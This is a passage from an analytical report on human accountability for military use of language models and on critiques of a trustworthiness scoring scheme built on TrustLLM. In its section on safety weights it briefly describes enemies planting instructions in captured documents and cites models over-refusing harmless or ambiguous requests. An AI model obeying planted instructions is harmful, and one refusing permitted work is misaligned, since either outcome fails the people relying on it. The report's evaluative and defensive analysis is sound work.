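American law makes it difficult to hold developers liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some lawsuits over design defects. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about but the government did not. A supplier of an ordinary commercial model might struggle to use this defence, since the government did not specify the design. Soldiers also generally can't sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. An army that wants developers to answer for defects would therefore do better to write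 that responsibility into the contract than to rely on the courts.

### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

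One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed that the system had sent the command to close it, not whether it had closed. The operators believed the valve was shut and acted accordingly. Blaming them for the accident overlooks the people who designed the panel.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking during self-driving and relied on a safety driver to step in. The driver was streaming a television programme on a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's safety planning and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and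 only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, was criminally punished.

A rule that a human must approve every plan can create the same problem. If a headquarters gives the planning officer ten minutes to approve a forty-page plan, the signature satisfies the rule and gives investigators someone to blame, but hardly makes the plan safer. Blaming the officer is fair only if they had enough time and information to judge the plan, training in how the model fails, and the authority to reject the plan.

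Unfair blame also distorts trust. Officers who expect to be blamed for every failure may protect themselves by rejecting sound plans, which is underreliance. The agency also has less reason to fix the system if inquiries always blame the officer. Elish's cases show how this can happen, but they are a handful of well-known accidents, so we can't estimate from them how often it does.

### Meaningful human control and the decision to delegate

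Critics of autonomous weapons have tried to prevent such empty approvals by demanding "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised from 2013. Perry notes that the phrase is often criticised for lacking a concrete definition. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) still lists it as a remedy, along with design constraints and oversight throughout a system's life.

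The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered one of the more precise definitions in 2018, with two conditions called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people in charge and to the relevant facts. If the commander wants to keep troops out of a village, for example, the plan should change when the village lies on the route. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

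An army can partly test tracking by changing the commander's stated aims and checking whether the plans change appropriately. Tracing is harder to satisfy with a language model, because the commander may accept responsibility without understanding the model's weaknesses, while the engineer who understands them may not feel responsible for a river crossing. Adding a person to the approval process doesn't by itself ensure that anyone has both the knowledge and the responsibility.

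The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness has a practical purpose, since a missile defence crew with seconds to act can't exercise the same judgement as a planning staff with two days. But unless somebody set a standard in advance, an investigator can't use the phrase to decide whether ten minutes was enough to review forty pages.

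International negotiators have not settled this question either. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, citing The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from a draft UN text in September 2026. One of these safeguards would have required a person to check certain targets identified by AI before a strike.

Another approach is to hold people responsible for the decision to delegate. Perry describes a shift towards "responsible human delegation", in which a person who knows how a system is likely to perform chooses to use it without direct oversight. Suppose a commander lets the staff use the model's fuel estimates unchecked, after 200 exercises in which the estimates were nearly always close to actual use. The commander is responsible for that policy even without supervising each estimate. If one estimate is badly wrong, investigators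 can ask whether the policy was reasonable given the record. A commander who did the same with forecasts of enemy movement, without any record, would have a much weaker defence.

This approach closes much of the supposed gap in responsibility, because somebody decided to use the model even if nobody could have predicted the specific error. It works only if that person had honest and current information. A supplier that hides a known weakness should answer for the decisions others make without knowing about it. The commander also needs to know about any change to the model and then decide again whether to use it.

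Fast adoption makes informed delegation harder. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) explain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for adopting frontier models, the most advanced available, within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. They support removing old barriers but argue that the Pentagon has not built up the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. A commander may therefore delegate to a model whose weaknesses nobody has had time to identify.

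### Does being answerable make people check more?

*Accountability and automation bias* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 2000) reports the founding experiment. Students carried out simulated flight tasks with help from an automated aid that sometimes failed. The researchers counted errors of omission, in which students missed a problem because the aid had not pointed it out, and errors of commission, in which students followed the aid's instruction even though more reliable instruments contradicted it.

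Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of both kinds of error than participants who did not have to answer for anything. Having to answer for speed or another part of the task did not bring the same benefit. An army that holds its planners strictly accountable for how quickly they finish might therefore get no more checking from them.

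A 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues is less encouraging. Telling some of the pilots in a simulator that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Perhaps professionals already feel answerable, so a reminder adds little. The study was small, though, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

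The evidence on language models is indirect. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong advice when they were paid for right answers and told the results, but they never had to justify a decision to anyone. Participants in Kim's study who thought aloud opened more sources, but they were working on different tasks. Defence research can't easily fill the gap. CSET, the Georgetown centre behind Konaev's review, pointed out that this research has concentrated more on building features such as auditability into systems than on studying people's trust.

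Whom people have to answer to also matters. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves, and when their audience is well informed and interested in how they reached their judgement. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks, because people who do know tend to adopt its view. A planning officer who has to justify the plan to a general known to favour the northern ford may look for reasons to choose it.

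An officer can answer for the outcome of a decision or for how they made it. Under outcome accountability, an officer is blamed if the crossing fails, even if every check was sound, and avoids blame if a careless plan succeeds. Under process accountability, the officer has to show that the checks were reasonable given the time and information available.

Process accountability has an advantage when errors are rare, because the penalty needed to make an officer check doesn't rise as the model improves. Suppose a reviewer examines one plan in ten, whatever its outcome, and always recognises a missing check. In the earlier calculation, a penalty above 20 would then make the officer check, since 0.1 × 20 = 2. But an officer can tick a box without doing the check, so the reviewer would need to ask what the officer compared the fuel figure with.

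Experiments disagree about whether people judge better when they answer for their process or for their outcomes. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that process accountability improved judgement, while outcome accountability alone did not. But in 2017 Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported that, in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, those who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for their process. Process accountability did help people share useful knowledge, and combining the two preserved some of the benefits of each.

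The tournament gave forecasters many questions and clear results to learn from. Fuel estimates are similar, because a staff can compare them with actual use every week. A river crossing happens once, and its success depends partly on luck and the enemy. It would therefore make sense to judge officers more by results when they estimate fuel and more by their reasoning when they plan a crossing.

### The rules in force

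The Pentagon's main rule on human responsibility for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last publicly revised in January 2023. The Pentagon says people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, treaties and rules of engagement. The weapons must also have performed adequately under realistic conditions. The directive covers weapon systems, so it probably doesn't apply to a chatbot that drafts a plan for a river crossing.

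An update to the directive is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to complete it. The Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*.

The memorandum covers more than weapons. It makes the whole "national security enterprise" responsible for assurance, which means ensuring that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The enterprise includes the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and others with a national security role. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum names no office to do this work and directs no funding for it. That slightly overstates the case, because the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security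 Agency must write a joint strategy for risk management and assurance and submit standard methods of testing. But writing a test method doesn't make someone answerable for whether a particular model was ready for use, so the officer at the river still could not name the person who is.

The memorandum also holds commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. A wrong fuel estimate would fall under a commander's ordinary duties. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. One of those policies is to prevent suppliers from materially changing a model without the government's knowledge and approval, which would help commanders who had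 relied on earlier tests when deciding to delegate.

Day-to-day oversight looks weaker. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, identifies the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer as the official with main responsibility for overseeing responsible AI in the department. That officer's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

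The GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. The department's guidelines encourage such monitoring, but they come from a 2021 memo and do not have the force of a department instruction.

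The Pentagon has been much more specific about software. Under an instruction in effect since 8 September 2026, developers remain fully accountable for code that AI generates or modifies, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must treat that code as unverified, get human approval for changes to safety-critical functions, and record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. An army could write a similar rule for plans, but planners would still be in a harder position than programmers, who can run their code before anyone depends on it.

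Congress may add requirements for weapons. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, ways for operators to intervene, and a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The repository would let one headquarters learn from another's mistakes. The annual defence authorisation was still a bill in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

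Medicine shows how liability rules can shape the use of advice. Under American malpractice law, liability generally depends on whether a doctor met the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would have done. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen explained in 2019 that a doctor who follows an AI system's unusual recommendation and harms a patient risks liability, while one who ignores it and gives standard treatment is usually safe, even if the system was right. The safest course for doctors is therefore to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of its value when it is more accurate than they are.

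A 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer suggests how jurors might judge such cases. In it, 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and then harmed a patient. When the system recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted the advice, but when it recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected it and gave standard care.

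Military inquiries don't follow malpractice law, but they could create the same incentives. If inquiries excuse officers whose plan matched both doctrine and the model's advice, officers will have little reason to question a plan when the two agree. They will also hesitate to adopt an unusual plan, however good the evidence for it. Inquiries that examine how officers checked a plan would give them a reason to look closely in both cases.

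## Can the trustworthiness of a language model be scored?

An official who is accountable for approving a model needs to compare it with the alternatives and justify the choice later. Perry offers the Trust Triad for this purpose. It divides character, competence and control into eight qualities, assigns tests to each, and weights every test by how much it matters for military decisions.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of trustworthiness on which to base a scoring scheme. In *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,006 publications, read 68 of them closely and found 18 different definitions of trust or trustworthiness. The most common elements were transparency, explainability and reliability, and Perry's comparison of models measures only reliability.

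### The tests and their weights

Twenty of the 22 tests come from TrustLLM, a benchmark that Huang, Sun and colleagues present in *Position*. The other two do not exist yet. The last column gives the total weight for each quality, which Perry does not calculate.

| Part | Quality | Tests and weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Machine ethics | ETHICS questions 1.4; clear moral choices 1.3; social norms 1.2; ambiguous moral choices 1.1; emotional awareness 1.0 | 6.0 |
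| Character | Fairness | Stereotypes 1.2; disparagement 1.2; preference 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Character | Safety | Jailbreaks 1.2; misuse 1.1; exaggerated safety 1.1; toxicity 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Competence | Truthfulness | Internal knowledge 1.5; adversarial factuality 1.5; external knowledge 1.4; hallucination 1.4; sycophancy 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Competence | Robustness | Unfamiliar material 1.4; natural noise 1.3 | 2.7 |
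| Competence | Privacy | All privacy tests 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Control | Transparency | Transparency Evaluation Score 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Control | Accountability | Attribution Traceability Score 1.3 | 1.3 |

Internal knowledge measures how well a model answers from memory, and external knowledge measures how well it judges a claim against evidence in the prompt. Adversarial factuality tests whether the model corrects a user who states something false, such as an officer who writes that a destroyed bridge is intact. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, and natural noise means flaws such as typing errors.

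Perry supports the weights with examples from military history. Factual accuracy comes first because poor intelligence about weapons of mass destruction shaped the Iraq war, and noise matters because the codebreakers before Midway worked from incomplete intercepts. These examples show that a quality can matter, but they don't justify giving it a weight of 1.5 rather than 1.4.

Some of the order is open to question. A planning staff would normally give the model its supply reports and maps, so using documents well should probably count for more than memory. Sycophancy also seems underweighted for an organisation where a general's preference may end up in the prompt. It is closely related to adversarial factuality, which has one of the two highest weights. Huang and colleagues found that less sycophantic models were better at catching users' factual errors.

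The number of tests affects the score as much as the weights do. The weights total 26.9. Control accounts for 2.6 of that, just under a tenth, while safety, which Perry says should play a limited role, accounts for 4.4. If an army used these weights unchanged, a model with zero for both transparency and accountability and perfect marks everywhere else would still score 0.90 out of 1.

### The case against safety and privacy

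Perry puts less emphasis on safety because civilian tests treat many legitimate military requests as dangerous. One list of questions that a responsible chatbot should decline covers malware, explosives and psychological manipulation. But cyber defence teams have to understand malware, bomb disposal teams have to understand explosives, and analysts have to recognise enemy propaganda. Models can also be too cautious. In TrustLLM's tests, the smallest Llama 2 model refused 57 per cent of harmless prompts.

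The objection is sound for tests that only count refusals of military topics. It is weaker for jailbreaks, which Perry considers less important because trained people will use the model on secure networks. Those people will still give it captured documents and intercepted messages. An enemy who expects this could plant instructions in the text, so resistance to such instructions protects the army as well as the public.

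Perry's choice of tests also works against his aim. Of the 27 tasks in TrustLLM, eight count a refusal as a success and only one counts it as a failure. On ambiguous moral choices, the Llama 2 models scored 99.9 per cent by declining to choose. A commander who wants a model to set out the options in a hard case could end up buying the one least willing to discuss them. A military test would need to include both legitimate and illegitimate requests, and count it as a mistake to refuse the first kind or comply with the second.

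Perry argues that secure networks and classification rules already reduce privacy risks, that useful models need large amounts of data, and that privacy is not among the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI. Yet he also calls protecting sensitive information paramount in national security. A secure network keeps outsiders away, but its users don't all have permission to see the same things. If a model can read both supply and intelligence files, its answer to a logistics officer's question about a village might name an informant there.

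TrustLLM wouldn't reveal this weakness. Its privacy tests include requests for the bank details and home addresses of invented people, and prompts to complete the email addresses of employees at Enron, the collapsed energy company. Given five examples, GPT-4 produced the right email address in up to 68 per cent of cases. An army can reasonably give such tests little weight, but it needs a better test of secrecy and should give secrecy a higher priority. That test should cover the system as the army has set it up, because instructions make a large difference. Google's PaLM 2 refused 8.9 per cent of requests for personal details under an ordinary prompt, and all of them when instructed to follow a privacy policy.

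### A ranking without scores

Perry calls his comparison a weighted assessment, but he did not multiply the results by weights because, he explains, the tests use scales too different to combine. Some measure accuracy, where higher is better, others measure toxicity, where lower is better, and one produces a correlation that can be negative. He instead took TrustLLM's rankings for 13 of its 16 models, sorted the tests by weight, and judged which models did well on the tests with the highest weights. He concluded that the models from OpenAI and Meta were the most viable candidates.

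That conclusion is now only of historical interest. Sun's *TrustLLM* (2024), the first version of the benchmark paper, appeared in January 2024 and covered models including GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models had long replaced by the time Perry's paper came out. An official could still repeat the method with current models, so its faults matter more than which models scored best.

Rankings don't show how good the models are. GPT-4 came first for internal knowledge, one of the two most heavily weighted tests, but averaged only about 42 per cent across the test's four sets of questions. Mistral 7B, whose second place Perry singles out, averaged 34 per cent. Rankings also don't show how far apart the models are. On clear moral choices, the first-placed model was 100 per cent accurate and the eighth was 98.5 per cent accurate. On internal knowledge, the gap between first and eighth place was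 18 percentage points.

Perry seems to have misread the rankings when he calls GPT-4 comparatively weak in explicit ethics and external knowledge. In Huang and colleagues' results, it had the highest average for external knowledge and came first on both tests that Perry's table lists under explicit ethics. Several first places, including these, appear to be missing from his table. A blank cell otherwise means that a model finished outside the top eight, so he may have mistaken first place for a poor result. On the ETHICS questions, though, first place meant 67.4 per cent accuracy, which is not good enough for a model that advises on air strikes.

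Perry also considers his weights validated because the models that did best on the most important tests did well on the others. But almost any set of weights would have produced this pattern. Huang and colleagues found that trustworthiness rankings often mirror rankings of general capability, so a more capable model tends to do better on many of the tests at once.

### What the tests asked

A weight is useful only if the test measures the risk the weight is meant to reflect. Perry gives hallucination a weight of 1.4 because a made-up supply shortage could send fuel to the wrong place. TrustLLM tests hallucination with four tasks. In one, the model picks the true statement from several options, and in the other three it judges whether an answer, a reply or a summary contains invented information. GPT-4's accuracy was 83.5 per cent on the multiple-choice questions and 15 per cent on the replies.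 None of the tasks has the model write anything like a plan, and a model that is good at spotting inventions in a text might still produce them in its own.

Handling of unfamiliar material also has a weight of 1.4, on the grounds that war rarely looks like the past, but TrustLLM tested this partly with online product reviews and artificial medical cases. The ETHICS questions have the same weight because a model that advises on targets has to understand proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. However, a typical question is whether it is wrong to copy a sleeping roommate's homework, which doesn't test understanding of that rule.

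Huang and colleagues tested the models only in English and warn that small changes to a prompt can change the results. They also say their tests cannot guarantee how a model will behave in the worst case, which is often the case a commander cares about most.

An army would do better to write its own tests under Perry's headings. For hallucination, testers could give the model 200 supply reports, ask for a plan from each, and count the plans that mention a shortage not found in the report. An official could then weigh the rate of invented shortages against the harm a mistake could cause. Perry recommends developing hallucination tests for the battlefield.

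### The two missing measurements

TrustLLM defines eight dimensions of trustworthiness but tests only six, leaving out transparency and accountability because they are hard to benchmark. How much transparency people need depends on the situation and on why they want the information. Huang and colleagues also discuss four obstacles to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996: too many people share the work, bugs seem inevitable, people blame the computer, and owners disclaim liability. These obstacles lie mostly in the organisations around a model, so testing the model alone would not reveal them.

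Perry gives both qualities a weight of 1.3 and acknowledges he could not measure either. The part of the Triad meant to keep people in charge therefore had no effect on his comparison. He mentions existing measures, such as how quickly an organisation detects a failure and how many risks it has identified. The second is ambiguous, because a long list of risks can mean a dangerous system or a careful search. Until better measures exist, he wants testers to use simulations, interviews and attempts to make the system fail.

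He also proposes two new scores. One, the Transparency Evaluation Score, would measure how well a model can explain itself to ordinary users and through technical records. It might combine users' satisfaction with the explanations, how clearly the system shows which parts of the input influenced the output, and how often the model hallucinates.

Two of these measures are a problem for scoring transparency. Satisfaction ratings could reward persuasive explanations, since people often feel helped by a fluent justification that has not improved their judgement. Hallucination already counts under competence, and counting it again here would raise the transparency score of an accurate but opaque model.

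A prediction test would be a better part of the score. An officer reads the model's explanation for choosing the northern ford and predicts what the model will recommend if the southern bank turns out to be less steep. Testers then change that fact and run the model again. If the explanation is useful, officers who read it should predict the new answer correctly more often than officers who saw only the plan.

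Anyone scoring trustworthiness would also have to specify whose understanding the score measures. According to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating transparency and accountability, an output can be transparent to an engineer reading raw probabilities but entirely opaque to a compliance officer. A single score averaged over engineers and planners might not be accurate for either group.

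The Attribution Traceability Score would show whether someone can trace a recommendation to specific inputs, decisions or human actions. It needs a unit to count, and the individual factual claim is a natural choice. Suppose a plan makes 40 claims, 30 of them cite a document, and 24 of those are supported by the document cited. The score would be 0.75 if testers counted all cited claims, but 0.60 if they counted only the supported ones. Testers could also alter one figure in a supply report and check whether an investigator, using only the records, can find where the error entered the plan.

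This score would apply to the installed system, because the same model could get 0.6 in a headquarters that keeps full records and zero in one that keeps none. So an official couldn't look it up in a public ranking. Even a perfect score would only show where a claim came from, and somebody would still have to be answerable for the claim.

Work published since TrustLLM covers parts of this gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades companies on how much they disclose about their models. These grades could help an army choose a supplier, but they don't measure whether an officer can understand a particular plan. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the record-keeping that traceability depends on. *LLM-FACETS* comes closest to Perry's two scores. It divides transparency into how well a model communicates its uncertainty, whether people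 can trace its output to sources, and whether they can audit the evaluation itself. No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to have become a standard test of transparency or traceability for plans like the officer's.

*Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), a paper on language models in education, notes that researchers increasingly use another language model to judge qualities that are hard to measure. This makes it important to audit the evaluation. If the judging model is also opaque, a good transparency score means little unless people have checked a sample of its decisions.

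*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) says that organisations using a benchmark to show that they comply with a rule should disclose details including how difficult the questions are, who wrote them, when they were last updated, and whether anyone has checked that the model did not see them in training. The live questions can stay secret. Any official using Perry's two scores would need the same information.

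### Weighted averages and minimum scores

Suppose that both scores existed and every test used a scale from 0 to 1. The obvious way to combine the results is a weighted average:

overall score = sum of (weight × result) / sum of weights

The table applies it to two imaginary models, using four of Perry's weights. A high result for hallucination means the model rarely invents things.

| Test | Weight | Model A | Model B |
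|---|---|---|---|
| Internal knowledge | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Hallucination | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Transparency | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Accountability | 1.3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.714** | **0.705** |

Model A wins, although nobody can trace anything it says. The average hides this because good marks for accuracy make up for the zero.

The result also depends on small differences in the weights. With equal weights, both models score exactly 0.70. If accountability had a weight of 1.4 instead of 1.3, model B would score higher. Nobody has shown that 1.3 is more accurate than 1.4, so the official would have no good reason to prefer A.

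The army could solve the underlying problem by requiring a minimum score on each quality. A minimum of 0.5 would rule out A but not B. The army could then use the weighted average to choose among the models that pass, where trading a little accuracy for a little transparency makes more sense. Changing the weights so that B wins would not solve the problem, because another model with slightly better accuracy could still make up for a zero.

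Perry often writes as if he had minimum scores in mind. He calls factual accuracy non-negotiable and says that a model without it "should be grounded". But he uses a weighted average, which lets high scores on other criteria make up for a low score on accuracy, and his highest weight is less than twice his lowest.

Minimum scores have drawbacks too, because a model that should pass can fail by chance. A model whose true result is 0.52 would score below 0.5 on a 100-question test about three times in ten. Setting a minimum for every test would make this worse. If a sound model had a 95 per cent chance of passing each of 22 independent tests, it would pass all of them only about a third of the time. An army should therefore reserve minimums for the few qualities whose failure no other strength can make up for, and test those qualities with enough questions to be confident in the result.

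The right minimum also depends on the task. In the earlier example, the officer at the river needed a plan to have a 98 per cent chance of being right before accepting it unchecked. Both imaginary models would probably fall short of that standard, but B could still draft plans for the staff to check. The official can't tell from an overall score of 0.705 which of these uses to approve.

### Asking users what they think

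A questionnaire called PT-LLM-8 measures how trustworthy users think a language model is, whereas the Triad rates the model itself. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues developed the questionnaire in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, starting from TrustLLM's dimensions. It has one item each for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with laws. The researchers tested it on 752 people in the UK, averaging about 29 years old, who rated the language model they used most.

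The eight-item scale covers transparency and accountability only as users perceive them, so someone who has never seen an audit trail can still give a model a high mark for accountability. Answers to the eight items were closely related (their internal consistency was 0.90 out of a maximum of 1), and a single underlying factor described them well. The total is therefore a reliable measure of general opinion. But these results also suggest that people may not judge the eight qualities separately, so a model that seems truthful may get credit for being accountable.

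Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest using the total to examine whether technical safeguards affect what users believe. They don't present it as evidence that a model deserves trust. An army could give its planners the questionnaire before and after a supplier replaced the model with a less accurate one. If the ratings stayed the same, the planners probably hadn't noticed the change and would need a warning.

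### Testing trust in the field

The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the Pentagon established in 2023 with Carnegie Mellon University, studies people and systems together. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the US Army's part of this work in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop wargame to live-fire exercises. Most of the systems were armed drones and four-legged robots, but one event included mission-planning AI.

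At several events, soldiers answered questions about trust before training, after training and after using the equipment. The researchers also lived alongside units for a month and used body cameras and microphones to record what soldiers said and did. In a virtual environment, they measured how much soldiers relied on the weapons. In one drone exercise, which ended when all three drones broke, the system performed better for some of the three groups than for others. This difference makes it possible to examine whether trust follows performance.

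The project also shows how hard it is to write a good questionnaire. The army's researchers wanted questions that suited combat, so they asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire. The questions did not group together in the analysis as they should have, and Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. They were still analysing the data and did not report how well the soldiers' trust matched the systems' reliability.

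An army could adapt the design to language models. It could give similar planning staffs the same tasks with models of different, known accuracy, and record which plans they accept, which they check and how much they say they trust the model. Suppose one staff accepts 85 per cent of the plans from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, and another accepts 84 per cent from a model that is right 60 per cent of the time. Of every 100 plans the second staff receives, it must accept at least 24 bad ones, because only 60 are good. The official would then know that these planners can't be relied on to notice a weak model, and have a reason to require a separate check before anyone acts on its plans.

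## How do accuracy, transparency and accountability combine?

In a working headquarters, accuracy, transparency and accountability act on the same mistakes at different points, whereas a weighted score simply adds them together. Accuracy determines how many wrong recommendations reach the staff. Accountability affects how often anyone checks the recommendations, and transparency affects how many of the wrong ones a checker can recognise.

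### A formula for the errors that get through

A simple formula can illustrate how the three interact. It isn't a finding from any experiment. Let N be the number of recommendations, p the model's accuracy, c the share of recommendations that people check, and d the share of errors they catch when they check:

errors that get through = N × (1 − p) × (1 − c × d)

The first part, N × (1 − p), is the number of errors the staff receive. They stop an error only if someone checks that recommendation and recognises the mistake, which happens for a share c × d of the errors. Suppose the staff receive 1,000 recommendations from a model that is right 95 per cent of the time. They check 30 per cent of the recommendations and catch 40 per cent of the errors in those they check. They therefore receive 50 errors, catch 6 and miss 44.

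| Situation | p | c | d | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 44 |
| Errors easier to recognise | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 38 |
| More checking | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 |
| More accurate model | 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 26 |
| More accurate model, less checking | 0.97 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 29 |

Making errors twice as easy to recognise doubles the number the staff catch, from 6 to 12. Checking three times as often triples it, to 18. Doing both multiplies it by six, to 36. That is 30 more errors caught, compared with 18 more if the separate gains were simply added, because errors are also easier to recognise in the extra checks. Since the effects multiply, the staff would catch nothing if they never opened the sources, however clear, or couldn't tell a bad plan from a good one.

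Improving the weaker of the two therefore usually prevents more errors. If a staff checks 90 per cent of recommendations (c) but catches only 40 per cent of the errors in those it checks (d), raising d to 50 per cent prevents 4.5 more errors, while raising c to 100 per cent prevents 2 more.

Accuracy helps even if nobody checks, and it helps most where checking is poor. Raising accuracy from 95 to 97 per cent prevents about 18 errors at the starting point, but fewer than 6 for the staff that lets only 14 through. People tend to check less as a system improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

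At the starting point, the more accurate model is an improvement even if the staff stop checking altogether, since 30 errors get through instead of 44. But if the staff had checked well enough to let only 14 errors through with the old model, more would get through with the better one if they began checking fewer than two-thirds of recommendations. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters were probably in a similar position.

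### What the formula leaves out

If each check takes ten minutes, raising the share of recommendations checked from 30 to 90 per cent takes another 100 hours. The extra checks prevent 12 errors if d is 0.4, or about one for every eight hours of work, and 24 if d is 0.8, or about one for every four. Transparency can therefore make checks more effective and reduce the time needed to prevent each error, provided that reading the extra material doesn't slow the checker down.

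Checkers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the sound recommendations they examined, a staff that checked 90 per cent of all recommendations would reject about 43 good plans while catching 36 bad ones. The checking would still be worthwhile if accepting a bad plan did more than about 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which is far below the officer's ratio of 50 to 1 at the river. For routine work where the two mistakes are about equally harmful, this much checking would do slightly more harm than good.

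The formula also assumes that every error is equally easy to catch. If 20 of the 50 errors come from an outdated supply report, a checker who compares the plan with that report will catch none of the 20. Even with c at 0.9 and d at 0.8 for the other 30, about 28 errors get through, twice as many as in the table. The remedy is to check against an independent source, for example by phoning the depot. But the formula underestimates how many errors a staff will catch if it knows where the model is weak. If the 30 per cent of recommendations it checks contain 60 per cent of the errors, it catches 12 instead of 6.

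The letters also do not match Perry's conditions exactly. Sources may prompt people to check, which raises c, while a fluent justification may make a wrong plan harder to recognise, which lowers d. Officers who know they must explain themselves may check more often and more carefully, and a supplier who has to answer for defects has a reason to raise p.

### What officers say they would trust

People do not necessarily weigh the three conditions by how many errors each prevents. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The services choose many of their generals and admirals from these colleges' students. According to Lushenko's article for West Point's Modern War Institute, nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, which produced more than 800 ratings.

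Each officer read nine short scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology to use against an equally powerful enemy. The survey randomly varied nine features of the technology: its platform, purpose, precision, autonomy and contribution to the mission, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, how it was regulated, and which other country used it. Officers then rated their trust from 1 to 5, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. This design is called a conjoint experiment. The features vary independently, so a researcher can estimate how much trust changes on average when one of them changes.

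| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Most, against 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum, against moderate | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International, against none | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | Full, against shared control with a person | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Gathering intelligence, against strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High, against medium | +0.05 |

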